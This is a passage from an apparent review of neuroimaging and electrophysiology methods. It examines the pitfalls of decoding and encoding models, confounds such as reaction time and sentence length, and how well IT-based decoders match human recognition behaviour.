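This undermines a standard precaution. Experimenters often have half the participants learn rule A first and the other half rule B, so that practice effects cancel across the group. Averaging signed differences does cancel these effects, but each participant still has a better-practised rule, which the decoder can detect.

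Todd and colleagues suggested using regression to remove the part of the activity that reaction time predicts, and then decoding what is left. In the example, this would bring accuracy down to 50%. They also applied the correction to new fMRI data from people switching between rules. Before the correction, their results resembled the published ones. The rules appeared to be decodable from prefrontal cortex with MVPA, while the conventional analysis showed no effect. After the correction, the rules were no longer decodable there.

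Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) replied in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*. They tried two ways of removing the effect of reaction time from their own data, and neither made much difference to rule decoding. They accepted that MVPA is more sensitive to unwanted differences between conditions, but attributed this to its greater sensitivity overall. They saw it as a reason to design experiments carefully rather than go back to averages.

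The two results are compatible, since the size of the problem depends on how much the rules differ in difficulty for each person. Neither shows how many earlier studies were affected. Correcting for reaction time can also remove real signal. If a region represents the rule and one rule takes longer to apply, part of the rule signal will correlate with reaction time and be removed with it. A loss of decoding after correction is therefore ambiguous, but decoding that survives is fairly good evidence that reaction time was not responsible.

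Another possible check is to fit the decoder on some people and test it on others. The decoder in the example would fail, because the direction of the difference varies from person to person. But a decoder that picked up a real rule signal might fail too, because fine patterns of activity don't line up well between brains.

The problem also weakens a common argument for distributed codes, that a pattern must be carrying the information if decoding succeeds where average activity shows nothing. Ritchie and colleagues cite a simulation by Davis and colleagues (2014) in which MVPA reliably decoded a signal that had no pattern and that conventional analysis missed.

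### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues use the orientation dispute to argue that the decoder's dictum is false. In their version, successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of activity represents. Their reconstruction of the reasoning behind it is roughly this:

1. Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about the conditions.
2. If the brain represents something with a population of neurons, there must be some way to decode it.
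3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format suited to its use.
4. A linear decoder reads activity in much the way that neurons do.
5. So whatever a linear decoder can read is in a format that the brain can use.

Some researchers, including Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), build the conclusion into their definition of explicit representation.

Ritchie and colleagues dispute the step from 4 to 5. A decoder and a neuron may both take weighted sums, but the decoder's weights can exploit any difference in the data, including one the brain doesn't use to distinguish the conditions. They call linear decoders "informationally greedy" for this reason. Most researchers already accept this objection to nonlinear decoders, and avoid them because they might extract information the brain could not. Restricting a decoder to weighted sums limits what it can compute, but does not make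 its input a neural code. For example, a linear decoder can read V1's radial map across millimetres of cortex, whether or not the brain uses that arrangement.

Decoding does not always work best in the region that specialises in a variable, because accuracy can depend more on how a region's neurons are arranged than on what they respond to. Area MT specialises in motion, and most of its neurons respond to a particular direction, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT. Later work traced V1's advantage to another large-scale response bias, which MT lacks.

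Some MVPA studies do not need the dictum. An experimenter who decodes a remembered grating from V1, or finds that expectation improves decoding there, may only want to show that memory or expectation affects the area. To support claims about representation, Ritchie and colleagues propose adding a psychological model that predicts behaviour, such as similarity judgements or reaction times, from the arrangement of the activity patterns.

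Calling the dictum false may be slightly too harsh, because its problem is the word "strong". Decoding is still evidence that a region represents a variable, and the evidence gets stronger with each alternative explanation that a control rules out. Its strength depends on how many other differences between the conditions could have produced the same score, and both disputes suggest that researchers tend to underestimate that number.

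### What another brain area receives

De-Wit and colleagues ask whether any other part of the brain can read the decoded signal, and even a perfectly controlled decoder would leave that question open. V2 is one of V1's main visual targets, and each V2 neuron receives input from only a small region of V1. An orientation decoder typically combines voxels from the whole of V1, so it may depend on comparisons between distant parts of V1 that no V2 neuron could make, although neurons in later visual areas might.

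V1 contains a map of the visual field, so an experimenter can work out where a stimulus is from the location of the activity. But a neuron elsewhere in the brain has no access to the physical position of the V1 neurons that send it spikes. Its response depends on which cells connect to it, and moving those cells while keeping their connections would not change that response. The patient DF, who has brain damage, has a map in V1 from which researchers can read the relative positions of objects, but she is severely impaired at judging these positions herself. A second patient, AG, has a largely normal map despite a massive loss of vision.

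These cases show that an experimenter can decode a location from the brain of a person who cannot report it. The activity may still be useful, since the damage may lie in whatever part of the brain reads it out.

de-Wit and colleagues suggest testing which aspect of activity in one area best predicts activity in the next. If a decoder's output from V1 predicted later activity in MT better than V1's overall activity did, that would be some evidence that MT responds to the pattern. They recognise that fMRI could miss the relevant signal altogether, for instance if V1 affected MT only through precisely timed spikes. They also accept that sometimes the experimenter is the intended reader, as when doctors use a scanner to find out whether an unresponsive patient is conscious.

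### Overlapping categories, errors and failures

*Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* (Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, 2021) adds four challenges that would remain even if scanners and receivers posed no difficulty.

Gessell and colleagues describe a problem of cross-cut categories. If every living thing in a set of pictures is small and every non-living thing is large, a decoder gets exactly the same score whether the experimenter labels the pictures as living and non-living or as small and large. They acknowledge that a new experiment with large living things and small non-living things, such as cows and teacups, would separate the two. Some further property might still coincide with the labels, but most scientific evidence has this limitation, so it seems more a reason for modesty than an objection to MVPA in particular. The problem has also occurred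 in practice, as orientation coincided with the effects of the edges for nine years before Carlson published his explanation.

The problem of misrepresentation is that decoding can't show when the brain has made a mistake. Suppose a decoder fitted to the labels "living" and "non-living" classifies a cow as non-living. Its output would be the same whether the brain had misrepresented the cow as non-living, the brain had correctly represented it as large, or the decoder had erred. Gessell and colleagues doubt that looking at trials on which people themselves gave the wrong answer would solve this, because people also make errors when they are tired or press the wrong button.

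A related difficulty, which they call the problem of orthogonalization, arises when an experimenter applies a decoder to something new. A decoder fitted to separate cats from dogs relies on the features that differ between them and ignores those they share. If dogs are friendlier than cats, the decoder may classify a friendly-looking teddy bear as a dog with high confidence. A rabbit, which has much more in common with both animals, may fall on the decision boundary.

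The decoder's score, w·r + b, is near zero both for activity that resembles the two categories equally and for activity that resembles neither. In a memory experiment, a score near zero might therefore mean that someone recalled both items or neither. Adding a third, neutral category helps, but the experimenter still doesn't know which features the decoder uses to identify the neutral category.

Failed decoding doesn't show that information is absent. The stimuli may have been unsuitable, the decoder too simple or the voxels too large. For instance, the signals from two groups of neurons with opposite preferences cancel out if the groups are intermingled within a voxel. Something like this seems to happen with faces. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) compared fMRI with single-neuron recordings in the face-selective areas of macaques. With either method, they could decode which way a face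 was turned. In the areas nearest the front of the brain, neurons also strongly distinguished one individual's face from another, but decoding identity from fMRI failed.

### Recordings from single neurons

Electrodes avoid the problems caused by pooling. A single neuron's preference can't be explained by voxels or blood vessels sampling columns irregularly, and groups of neurons with opposite preferences don't cancel out. Electrodes also record spikes, which other neurons receive. But most of the other objections still apply, and Gessell and colleagues expect versions of their four challenges to apply to nearly any technique.

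Vignetting affects any neuron that responds to a place where the contrast changes. Roth and colleagues suspect that it contributed to reports of orientation preferences in the mouse thalamus. In one study the grating filled a screen 75 degrees wide, but mouse neurons have such large receptive fields that many may have responded to the edges of the screen. *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus* (2023) attributes some of the orientation tuning in the mouse superior colliculus, which helps direct eye and head movements, to the same kind of cause.

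Reaction time can also confound spike decoding. If a monkey finds one rule harder and takes longer to decide, neurons that fire until it decides will distinguish the rules. Averaging accuracies over animals or sessions discards the direction of the difference, just as averaging over people does. Monkey experiments usually involve only a few animals, so the experimenter can at least examine each one's reaction times.

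Recording with electrodes instead of fMRI does not remove confounds in the stimuli. The animals in a set of pictures may still be rounder or darker than the vehicles. Null results also remain ambiguous, because electrodes may record from too few neurons, whereas a voxel includes too many. Electrodes can easily miss a variable that only a small number of cells carry.

It also remains unclear how the receiving neurons use the signal. Cells in V1 fire when an edge appears, and textbooks often describe them as representing edges. de-Wit and colleagues point out that V2 might respond only when a particular group of these cells fires together, or when their spikes arrive at a particular moment. On another account, some V1 cells signal that a line has ended where later areas had predicted it would continue. Recordings from V1 could look the same in each case, so distinguishing between them requires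 evidence of how V1 spikes affect the neurons that receive them.

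## Encoding models compared with decoding models

A decoder can distinguish vertical from horizontal stripes as long as the two orientations produce different activity in V1. Encoding is harder because the model has to predict how strongly each neuron or voxel will respond. Two theories may imply that the same information is decodable but predict different responses.

### What each direction can test

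Either an encoding model or a decoding model can test whether a region carries information about a variable, because responses that depend on the variable also help to predict it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that decoders have a practical advantage for this purpose, since they combine all the voxels and can cancel noise that the voxels share. Encoding models typically predict each voxel separately and ignore the shared noise.

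Some decoders reconstruct the picture a person is looking at, rather than just choosing between two categories. The reconstructions look better if the experimenter allows only realistic images as output, but some of the realistic detail then comes from this restriction and not from brain activity.

The direction of the model matters more when the experimenter wants to test a theory of what the region computes. In a sensory experiment, the stimulus causes the brain activity, and an encoding model follows that causal direction. It can take in a new photograph and predict the response. A decoder of the stimulus goes from effect to cause. Decoders that predict what the animal will do also follow the causal direction, though Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that few studies use them.

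Encoding models usually have two parts. A fixed and often very nonlinear part, such as a layer of an image-recognition network, turns each stimulus into a list of features f. The experimenter then fits a linear map from these features to each voxel or neuron:

ŷ = v·f + c

where v holds one weight per feature and c is a constant. The usual score on held-out stimuli is the explained variance,

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average response).

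A model that predicts the data perfectly scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. Noise in the data keeps even a correct model below 1, so researchers often estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score the noise allows. If the ceiling is 0.5, two hypothetical models that score 0.40 and 0.25 explain 80% and 50% of what any model could explain.

Encoding models are attractive mainly because researchers can compare how well different models predict brain activity. One model's score on its own shows little, because even a bad model with many fitted weights can predict better than chance. Kriegeskorte and Douglas compare this with a correlation, which shows that two quantities are related but not that the relation is linear.

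### Distances between responses

Fitting a weight for every feature and voxel takes a lot of data. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) usually avoids the fitting by comparing distances. The experimenter measures how far apart the brain's responses to each pair of stimuli are, does the same for the model's features, and checks whether the two sets of distances agree. Pattern component modelling (PCM) works with a closely related table, whose entry for stimuli i and j is the product G_ij = r_i·r_j of their response vectors. The table determines the distances:

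d_ij² = G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij

A linear encoding model also predicts this table if the experimenter assumes in advance that its weights are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Ridge regression, which penalises a model for the sum of its squared weights, amounts to this assumption. Under this assumption, the predicted table is proportional to FFᵀ, where F lists the features with one row per stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Douglas, drawing on a 2017 paper by Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, therefore treat all three methods as tests of the same kind of hypothesis, about how the responses are arranged in space. With suitable corrections for noise, the table of distances also fully characterises the linearly decodable information.

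Encoding models show which voxels a theory explains. Representational similarity analysis needs less data and handles shared noise easily. Pattern component modelling can distinguish theories better but relies on stronger assumptions.

None of them can identify the features themselves. Suppose the stimuli are large and small animals and large and small objects, and a voxel's response is 3 × animal + 1 × large, where each feature is +1 or −1. Now replace these features with two others. The first is √2 for large animals, −√2 for small objects and 0 otherwise, and the second is √2 for small animals, −√2 for large objects and 0 otherwise. Weights of 2√2 and √2 reproduce the voxel's response exactly. The squared weights add up to 10 in both cases, so ridge regression penalizes both descriptions equally. Diedrichsen has called it the feature fallacy to conclude that the voxel encodes "animal" and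 "large" because a model with those features fits.

### A large weight where there is no signal

Researchers who want to know where in the brain a signal is cannot rely on a map of the decoder's weights, because a decoder also gives weight to neurons or voxels that only help it to cancel shared noise, like neuron 2 in the example with cats and dogs. The simplest case in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) has two channels. Channel 1 records a signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. The best decoder subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, so both get equally large weights. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

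The silent channel can even get the larger weight, and the weight can be positive. In another of their examples, two conditions have these properties:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average in condition A | +1.5 | 0 |
| Average in condition B | −1.5 | 0 |
| Variance of the noise | 1.02 | 0.15 |
| Correlation with the condition | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Decoder weight | 1 | 2 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

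The noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions (its covariance is −0.30). When noise pushes channel 1 up, channel 2 usually falls, though by less. Adding channel 2 twice therefore cancels much of the noise, whose variance drops from 1.02 to

1.02 + 4 × (−0.30) + 4 × 0.15 = 0.42

The difference between the conditions stays the same, and the decoder's output correlates with the condition at 0.92.

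The bottom row of the table is Haufe and colleagues' remedy. For a decoder with output ŝ = w·x, they compute

a = Σ_x w / Var(ŝ)

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the recorded data. Each entry of a is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output, divided by the variance of that output. Here the two covariances are 2.67 and 0, and the variance is 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0) and correctly picks out channel 1.

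The pattern shows where the decoder's output appears in the recordings, so it is only as good as the decoder. The remedy in effect turns the decoder into an encoding model. For ordinary least-squares decoding, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the condition, which an experimenter could compute one channel at a time without a decoder.

But an encoding model's weights can mislead in the same way when its features are correlated. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a voxel that responds only to faces. Features unrelated to faces might still get large weights if together they capture the settings in which faces tend to appear.

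### Causes and effects

Haufe and colleagues' results suggest that encoding models are easier to interpret, but that depends on the experiment. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, distinguish experiments in which a stimulus comes before the brain activity from experiments in which the activity comes before a response, such as a movement. They call a measured piece of activity relevant in encoding if it varies with the condition, and relevant in decoding if leaving it out makes the condition harder to decode from everything else. Their rules are:

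| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | Stimulus before activity | Activity before response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
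| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

When an experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, brain activity can't have caused the stimulus, and nothing else can have caused both, so any activity that varies with the stimulus is an effect of it. The experimenter can't randomise a person's own response, so activity that precedes a button press might cause it, or some unmeasured activity might cause both.

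Decoding alone is inconclusive in either kind of experiment. Haufe and colleagues' second channel is relevant in decoding but is not an effect of the stimulus. An effect of the stimulus can also be irrelevant in decoding. For example, if a picture affected IT only through V1, complete recordings from V1 would make IT irrelevant.

Combining the two models supports conclusions that neither supports alone. Weichwald and colleagues used EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp, to record from 18 men instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms of 8 to 14 cycles per second over sensorimotor or visual areas appeared to be direct effects of the instruction, but only in the sense that the effect did not pass through anything else the researchers had measured. Rhythms in some higher areas were relevant in encoding but not in decoding, which suggests that the instruction affected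 them only through other brain activity.

The rules also assume that causal effects never cancel exactly and that the experimenter can detect every dependence in the data. A small experiment can easily miss a dependence, so the rows of the table that contain a "no" are hard to establish. Even the clearest rule in the table, that activity is an effect of the stimulus, leaves open whether the brain uses that activity.

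### Binary numbers from decimal digits

The encoding analogue of the decoder's dictum is that a region represents a set of features if those features predict its responses to new stimuli. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018), in *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, tested this inference on simulated data with a known code.

They treated the numbers from 0 to 99,999 as stimuli. The "brain" response to each number was its 17-digit binary form, with each digit standing in for a voxel, and the encoding model's features were the number's five decimal digits. For 3,497, the features were 0, 3, 4, 9 and 7, and the voxels were 00000110110101001. They fitted a linear map on 90% of the numbers and used it to predict the binary patterns of the rest. For each prediction, they ranked the test numbers by how closely their true patterns matched it. On average, the correct number ranked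 above 70% of the test numbers, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model succeeds because it predicts a number's rough size, which both notations reflect, but it captures hardly anything else about the binary code. The leading binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so the leading decimal digit nearly determines it, and a weighted sum of the decimal digits explains about two-thirds of its variance. The last binary digit is 1 for odd numbers. Because odd and even digits alternate, the same kind of sum explains only about 3% of that digit's variance.

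The fit rules out the possibility that the brain gives each number an arbitrary pattern, because then no features could have predicted the patterns of new numbers. But a systematic relation between two codes doesn't make them the same code. Popov and colleagues apply this point to an fMRI study by Fernandino and colleagues (2016), who predicted activity in areas that process meaning from ratings of how strongly words relate to colour, motion, sound, shape and action. Fernandino and colleagues concluded that the brain represents concepts as combinations of sensory and motor features. The areas might instead encode which words tend to occur together, since that correlates with the ratings.

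Comparing several models helps only if a good one is among them. In the simulation, a model built on binary digits would have predicted every pattern perfectly and easily outperformed the decimal model. Nobody knows whether the candidate models for the brain include an equivalent of the binary model.

### How much the fitted map may do

Much of an encoding model's success can come from the map that the experimenter fits between its features and the brain. RSA in its basic form involves no fitting and compares the model's distances directly with the brain's. A linear encoding model can weight the features differently for each voxel. An intermediate option is to fit one weight per feature, shared by all the voxels.

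*Beyond linear regression* (2022) questions the common practice of using linear maps by default. Researchers have many different reasons for wanting maps to be accurate, interpretable or biologically plausible, and the paper argues that these reasons don't correspond to the division between linear and nonlinear maps. It recommends estimating a map's complexity instead, since a linear map with thousands of free weights can be more complex than a nonlinear one with three.

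There is good evidence that linear maps can be too permissive. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted linear maps from each of twenty vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. It then generated artificial judgements from each fitted model and tested whether that same model would fit them best. With a few thousand judgements for fitting, it did so less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. More data helped, but the improvement levelled off. The errors were also systematic, and one model often gave the best fit to data that another had generated. The data were behavioural judgements, not brain recordings, but neuroscientists often fit the same kind of map with far fewer stimuli.

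### Using other animals as the standard

A model should not be expected to match a brain perfectly, because two animals' brains also differ. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose treating the model as another animal. The experimenter looks for the strictest class of maps that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, which they call the inter-animal transform class. The experimenter then uses the same class to compare the model with an animal.

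The study first compared the responses to 10,000 images of artificial networks that had the same design but different random starting weights and training orders. Each unit in these networks sums its inputs and passes the total x through a fixed curve, ln(1 + eˣ). Before this step, the responses of two networks were nearly linear transformations of each other. After it, a linear map from one network to the other fit only moderately well in the middle layers, but the inputs to the next layer were again linearly related.

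Suppose a unit in network B receives the sum of the inputs to two units in network A. Inputs of 2 and −2 add up to 0, as do inputs of 0 and 0, so B's unit outputs 0.69 both times. But A's units output 2.13 and 0.13 in the first case and 0.69 each in the second, so the sum of their outputs doesn't predict B's output. Thobani and colleagues' map inverts the activation function, applies fitted weights and then applies the activation function again. In this example, it turns 2.13 and 0.13 back into 2 and −2 and adds them to get 0, which the activation function turns into 0.69. In the simulated networks, this map predicted considerably better than a linear map. A seven-layer network fitted to a million responses hardly improved on it.

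In this respect linear maps are too restrictive, since they make two closely related networks look more different than they are. Stricter maps are worse still. Soft matching pairs individual neurons that respond alike, while allowing for populations of different sizes, and many researchers expected it to be better at telling one mechanism from another. Thobani and colleagues measured this ability with

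s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between an area's responses and those of the same area in other animals, and b is its average dissimilarity to other areas. If a strict map makes everything look different, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the score is only 0.11. A looser map with a = 0.3 and b = 0.6 scores 0.5 (the figures are invented). A map has to recognise the same area in another animal before it can usefully separate it from different areas.

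The results in real brains were similar, though not identical:

| Population | Recordings | Best prediction of the same area in others |
|---|---|---|
| 31 mice | Electrodes in 6 areas, 118 stimuli | Linear map with an approximate correction for the curve |
| People | fMRI of 7 visual areas, 1,000 images | Ridge regression |

Soft matching did poorly in both, at predicting and at separating areas. In people, correcting for the curve was not noticeably better than ridge regression, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show the effect. Linear maps with few nonzero weights, which are stricter than ridge regression but looser than soft matching, also lost accuracy.

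Researchers normally use linear maps to predict the brain from the model. Because two animals should predict each other, Thobani and colleagues fitted maps in both directions. In the human data, predicting the brain from the models barely separated one model from another, whereas predicting the models from the brain separated them strongly. This asymmetry is expected, because a linear map from model to brain can give zero weight to model features that have no counterpart in the brain, so those features don't lower the model's score. In the other direction, the map has to predict those features from the brain and fails.

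This partly reconciles the two complaints about linear maps, because a one-way linear fit can penalize a model too little for its extra features and too much for failing to match a neuron's activation curve. But Thobani and colleagues tried only a few classes of map, so a better one may exist. In the brain-to-model direction, a feature may also look unpredictable only because the electrodes missed the neurons that carry it. In the mice, fitting in both directions made the methods about equally good at separating models, so the advantage of one method over the others may depend on the data.

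Even with the right map, two models with the same overall accuracy score may predict different dimensions of a brain region's response well. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) breaks the response of a target region into dimensions, finds which ones other people's brains can predict, and tests whether the model predicts the same ones.

### Language models and the length of a sentence

A language model's good fit to brain recordings can owe much to simple features. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with brain recordings of people reading or listening. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, explained all of the explainable variance in one dataset. Many took this as a sign that the brain also works by predicting words, but untrained models with random weights did well too.

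Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same three datasets. They concentrated on fMRI from two experiments in which people read short passages, one with 384 sentences and nine people, the other with 243 sentences and six people. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from one passage often ended up in different sets. Brain activity changes slowly, so a map can predict the response to one sentence from the response to the sentence before. To show how much this mattered, the team built features that contained no information about language. Sentences had similar features if they were close together in the same passage, and unrelated features if they came from different passages. With random splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL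 did.

When the team instead kept whole passages together in splitting the data, GPT2-XL's middle layers predicted best, although they had predicted worst with random splits. For the untrained version of GPT2-XL, the length of each sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98% of what the model explained in one experiment and all of it in the other. The untrained model's activity reflects sentence length because the researchers summed it over the words of each sentence, and each word adds a slightly positive amount, so longer sentences have larger totals. The model also labels each word with its position, even before training.

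For the trained model, simple features left more unexplained. The table gives the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that each set of features accounted for:

| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also word meanings, ignoring context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also which sense of a word applies | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

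Word meaning is part of language, so this isn't an artefact in the way that sentence length is, but it gives little support to the idea that the model and the brain combine words in the same way. GPT2-XL's R² was also only 0.03 to 0.04 before noise correction. In recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, a word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82% of what the trained model explained. In the third dataset, fMRI of people listening to stories, the model did no better than chance. Feghhi and colleagues did not analyse datasets with many hours of recording per person, where complex features might add much more.

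Hadidi, Feghhi and Song later extended the analysis to more models, methods and datasets and again found that position and word rate could compete with trained models. They also note that many studies avoid these pitfalls. A review of their work in *Open reviews* (2025) likewise attributes the problem of random splits to one line of papers.

Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between language models and fMRI survive when the number of dimensions is reduced, so they aren't just a by-product of having so many features. That check doesn't rule out sentence length or position as explanations, since these need very few dimensions. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied a much stricter series of tests, and none of 146 comparisons passed. The tests may be too strict, because when Jia replaced the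 model with one brain, it passed a reduced set of them in one dataset and failed in another.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predict brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The layers that predicted brain activity best did not stand out on a measure of how surprising each word is, as they should if the match arose because both brains and models predict upcoming words. A measure of how much each layer compresses its information also failed to explain which layers predicted best. The match may come mostly from the meanings of individual words, which would be about the same however a brain or model combines them.

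## Comparing decoded information with behaviour

A decoder can identify objects from IT activity and still make different mistakes from a person or animal doing the same task. People easily tell a car from a fruit, struggle to tell two similar faces apart, and take longer on some pictures than others. If the brain reads IT activity roughly as a linear decoder does, the decoder should succeed and fail on the same pictures as the observer, and its output should predict which pictures take the observer longer.

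### Average accuracy and the pattern across tests

Researchers often score recognition with d′, computed here from an observer's answers:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

In a test of recognising cars, the hit rate is the share of cars that the observer calls cars, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that the observer calls cars. Z converts each proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a d′ of 2 means about 84% correct for an observer who favours neither answer. In this invented example, two decoders attempt four tests:

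| Test | People | Decoder A | Decoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any car, fixed view | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Any car, varied views | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| One model of car, fixed view | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One model of car, varied views | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Median ratio to people's d′ | | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 1 | 0 |

Decoder A performs half as well as people on every test, but the tests have the same order of difficulty for it as for people. Recording more neurons would probably bring it up to their level. Decoder B typically performs as well as people, so an experimenter who looked only at typical accuracy would choose it. However, it performs very poorly when the view changes, and it recognises one model of car more accurately than cars in general. Recording more neurons would raise its scores but might not correct their order.

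### Sixty-four recognition tests

Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates Accurately Predict*, made this comparison on a large scale. They created 5,760 images by placing 64 computer models of objects on random natural backgrounds. The objects were eight each of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Some images showed an object in a fixed view, while in others its position, size and rotation varied moderately or widely.

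The researchers recruited 104 people online, who saw each image for 100 milliseconds and then picked one of eight answers. The options were the eight categories, eight cars or eight faces. Twenty-four possible answers at three levels of variation make 72 tests. The researchers dropped the eight tests of individual faces in widely varied views, because people did no better than chance. In the remaining 64, d′ averaged 3.46 for categories, 1.49 for individual cars and 0.50 for individual faces. People largely agreed on which tests were hard, with a typical rank correlation of 0.93 between individual and pooled scores.

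Two monkeys looked at the same images while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot. For each possible answer, the team fitted a linear decoder to firing rates between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appeared. For each new image, the predicted answer was the one whose decoder gave the largest output. The team repeated this analysis with the images' pixels and with a simulated V1.

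Decoders based on pixels, V4 or simulated V1 all failed to reproduce the human pattern. Decoders using about 100 or more IT sites predicted a pattern that matched the pooled human scores as well as one person's scores did. The V4 decoders failed in much the same way as decoder B. They did better than people on some fixed-view tests but much worse on varied views, so adding sites could not fix the pattern. V4 neurons also respond to smaller parts of the visual field than IT neurons, which might have disadvantaged them when objects changed position. The researchers therefore ran 32 tests with every object at the centre. In these tests, the rank correlation with people was −0.20 for V4 and 0.87 for IT, compared with 0.89 for an individual.

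IT's success is more impressive because V4 failed, which shows that not every well-fitted decoder passes. But more than one way of reading IT produces the match. Majaj and colleagues tried 944 kinds of decoder across all their sources of data. For IT, removing the noise shared between sites made no measurable difference, and neither did dividing the response into windows as short as 10 milliseconds. Using only face-selective sites for the face tests did not improve the match either. The team cautions that these results don't refute more elaborate codes.

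### The estimate of 60,000 neurons

The recorded IT sites reproduced the order of the tests but not people's level of accuracy. To estimate how many neurons that would take, Majaj and colleagues extrapolated from the recorded sites and got 529. However, they had averaged each site's response over about 50 presentations of an image, whereas a person sees the image once. Most sites also picked up several neurons. Single presentations required about 60 times as many sites, and single neurons about twice as many again:

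529 × 60 × 2 ≈ 63,000

They round this to 60,000 neurons, far fewer than the roughly 10 million that they estimate send signals out of IT. The figure is based on about 40 training images per object, and a decoder trained on fewer images would need more neurons. Noise shared among that many neurons could also change the estimate.

The same extrapolation for V4 gives about 22,000 averaged sites, which would match people's typical accuracy without reproducing the pattern. Typical accuracy is therefore weak evidence, because an experimenter can often match it just by choosing the number of neurons.

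### From tests to single images

An average over a whole test hides differences between its images. Two decoders could recognise cars equally well overall but miss different cars. Image-by-image comparisons, which Majaj and colleagues left to later work, are more demanding because the decoder has to predict hundreds or thousands of separate scores. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex following object training*, for example, reports a d′ for each image, calculated from the predictions of decoders that were not fitted to that image. Researchers also found the delay for challenge images by comparing decoders with monkeys one image at a time.

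The assumption that monkeys and people see alike also holds less well in finer comparisons. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques and humans* reports a correlation of 0.77 between macaques' and people's image-by-image performance, compared with 0.90 between two sets of human data on the same images. The assumption is a reasonable approximation, but a decoder that reproduced a monkey's behaviour perfectly would still differ from people on some images.

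The word-reading study, *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, made a similar comparison between species, using groups of stimuli rather than whole tests or single images. It sorted 616 letter strings into ten groups and measured how hard each group was for trained baboons to classify. Decoders fitted to IT activity in untrained macaques had a similar pattern of difficulty, with a noise-adjusted correlation of 0.64, compared with only 0.11 for V4.

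A decoder can also be tested on whether it predicts changes in behaviour. In *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) combined the earlier link between IT and behaviour with a model of how visual experience changes single IT neurons. They used the combination to predict how people's recognition would change after similar experience. This is a harder test than fitting a fixed pattern of behaviour, though a failure could come from either the link to behaviour or the model of neural change.

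### Correct and incorrect trials

Comparing correct trials with errors can reveal a difference between two areas that both carry decodable information. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) recorded fMRI activity while people categorised objects. They could decode the category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a region that responds to object shape. The category pattern was stronger on correct trials than on errors in LOC, but not in the early areas. de-Wit and colleagues discuss this experiment as one way to find out whether the cortex uses the information that an experimenter can decode.

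If people had looked away or blinked on error trials, decoding should have been worse in the early areas too. A lapse of attention is harder to exclude, because it might affect LOC more than the early areas. The result also depends on which behaviour the experimenter measures. Within LOC, Williams and colleagues found that decoded information matched behaviour in the lateral part but not in the posterior fusiform part. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* found the reverse when it compared activity patterns with how similar people judged shapes to be. The shapes in that study differed more subtly, so judgements of coarse category and fine similarity may depend on different parts of LOC.

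Monkey recordings show a similar link. *Neural signature of the perceptual decision in the neural population responses of the inferior temporal cortex* found no significant category information in IT on trials that the monkeys got wrong. For the target-search task, Roth and Rust fitted a linear decoder to correct trials and tested it on pairs of trials from the same condition, one correct and one wrong. The decoder scored below chance on the wrong trials, which means that the activity tended to resemble the activity for the other answer, the one the monkey gave. A score at chance could have meant that the signal was merely weak.

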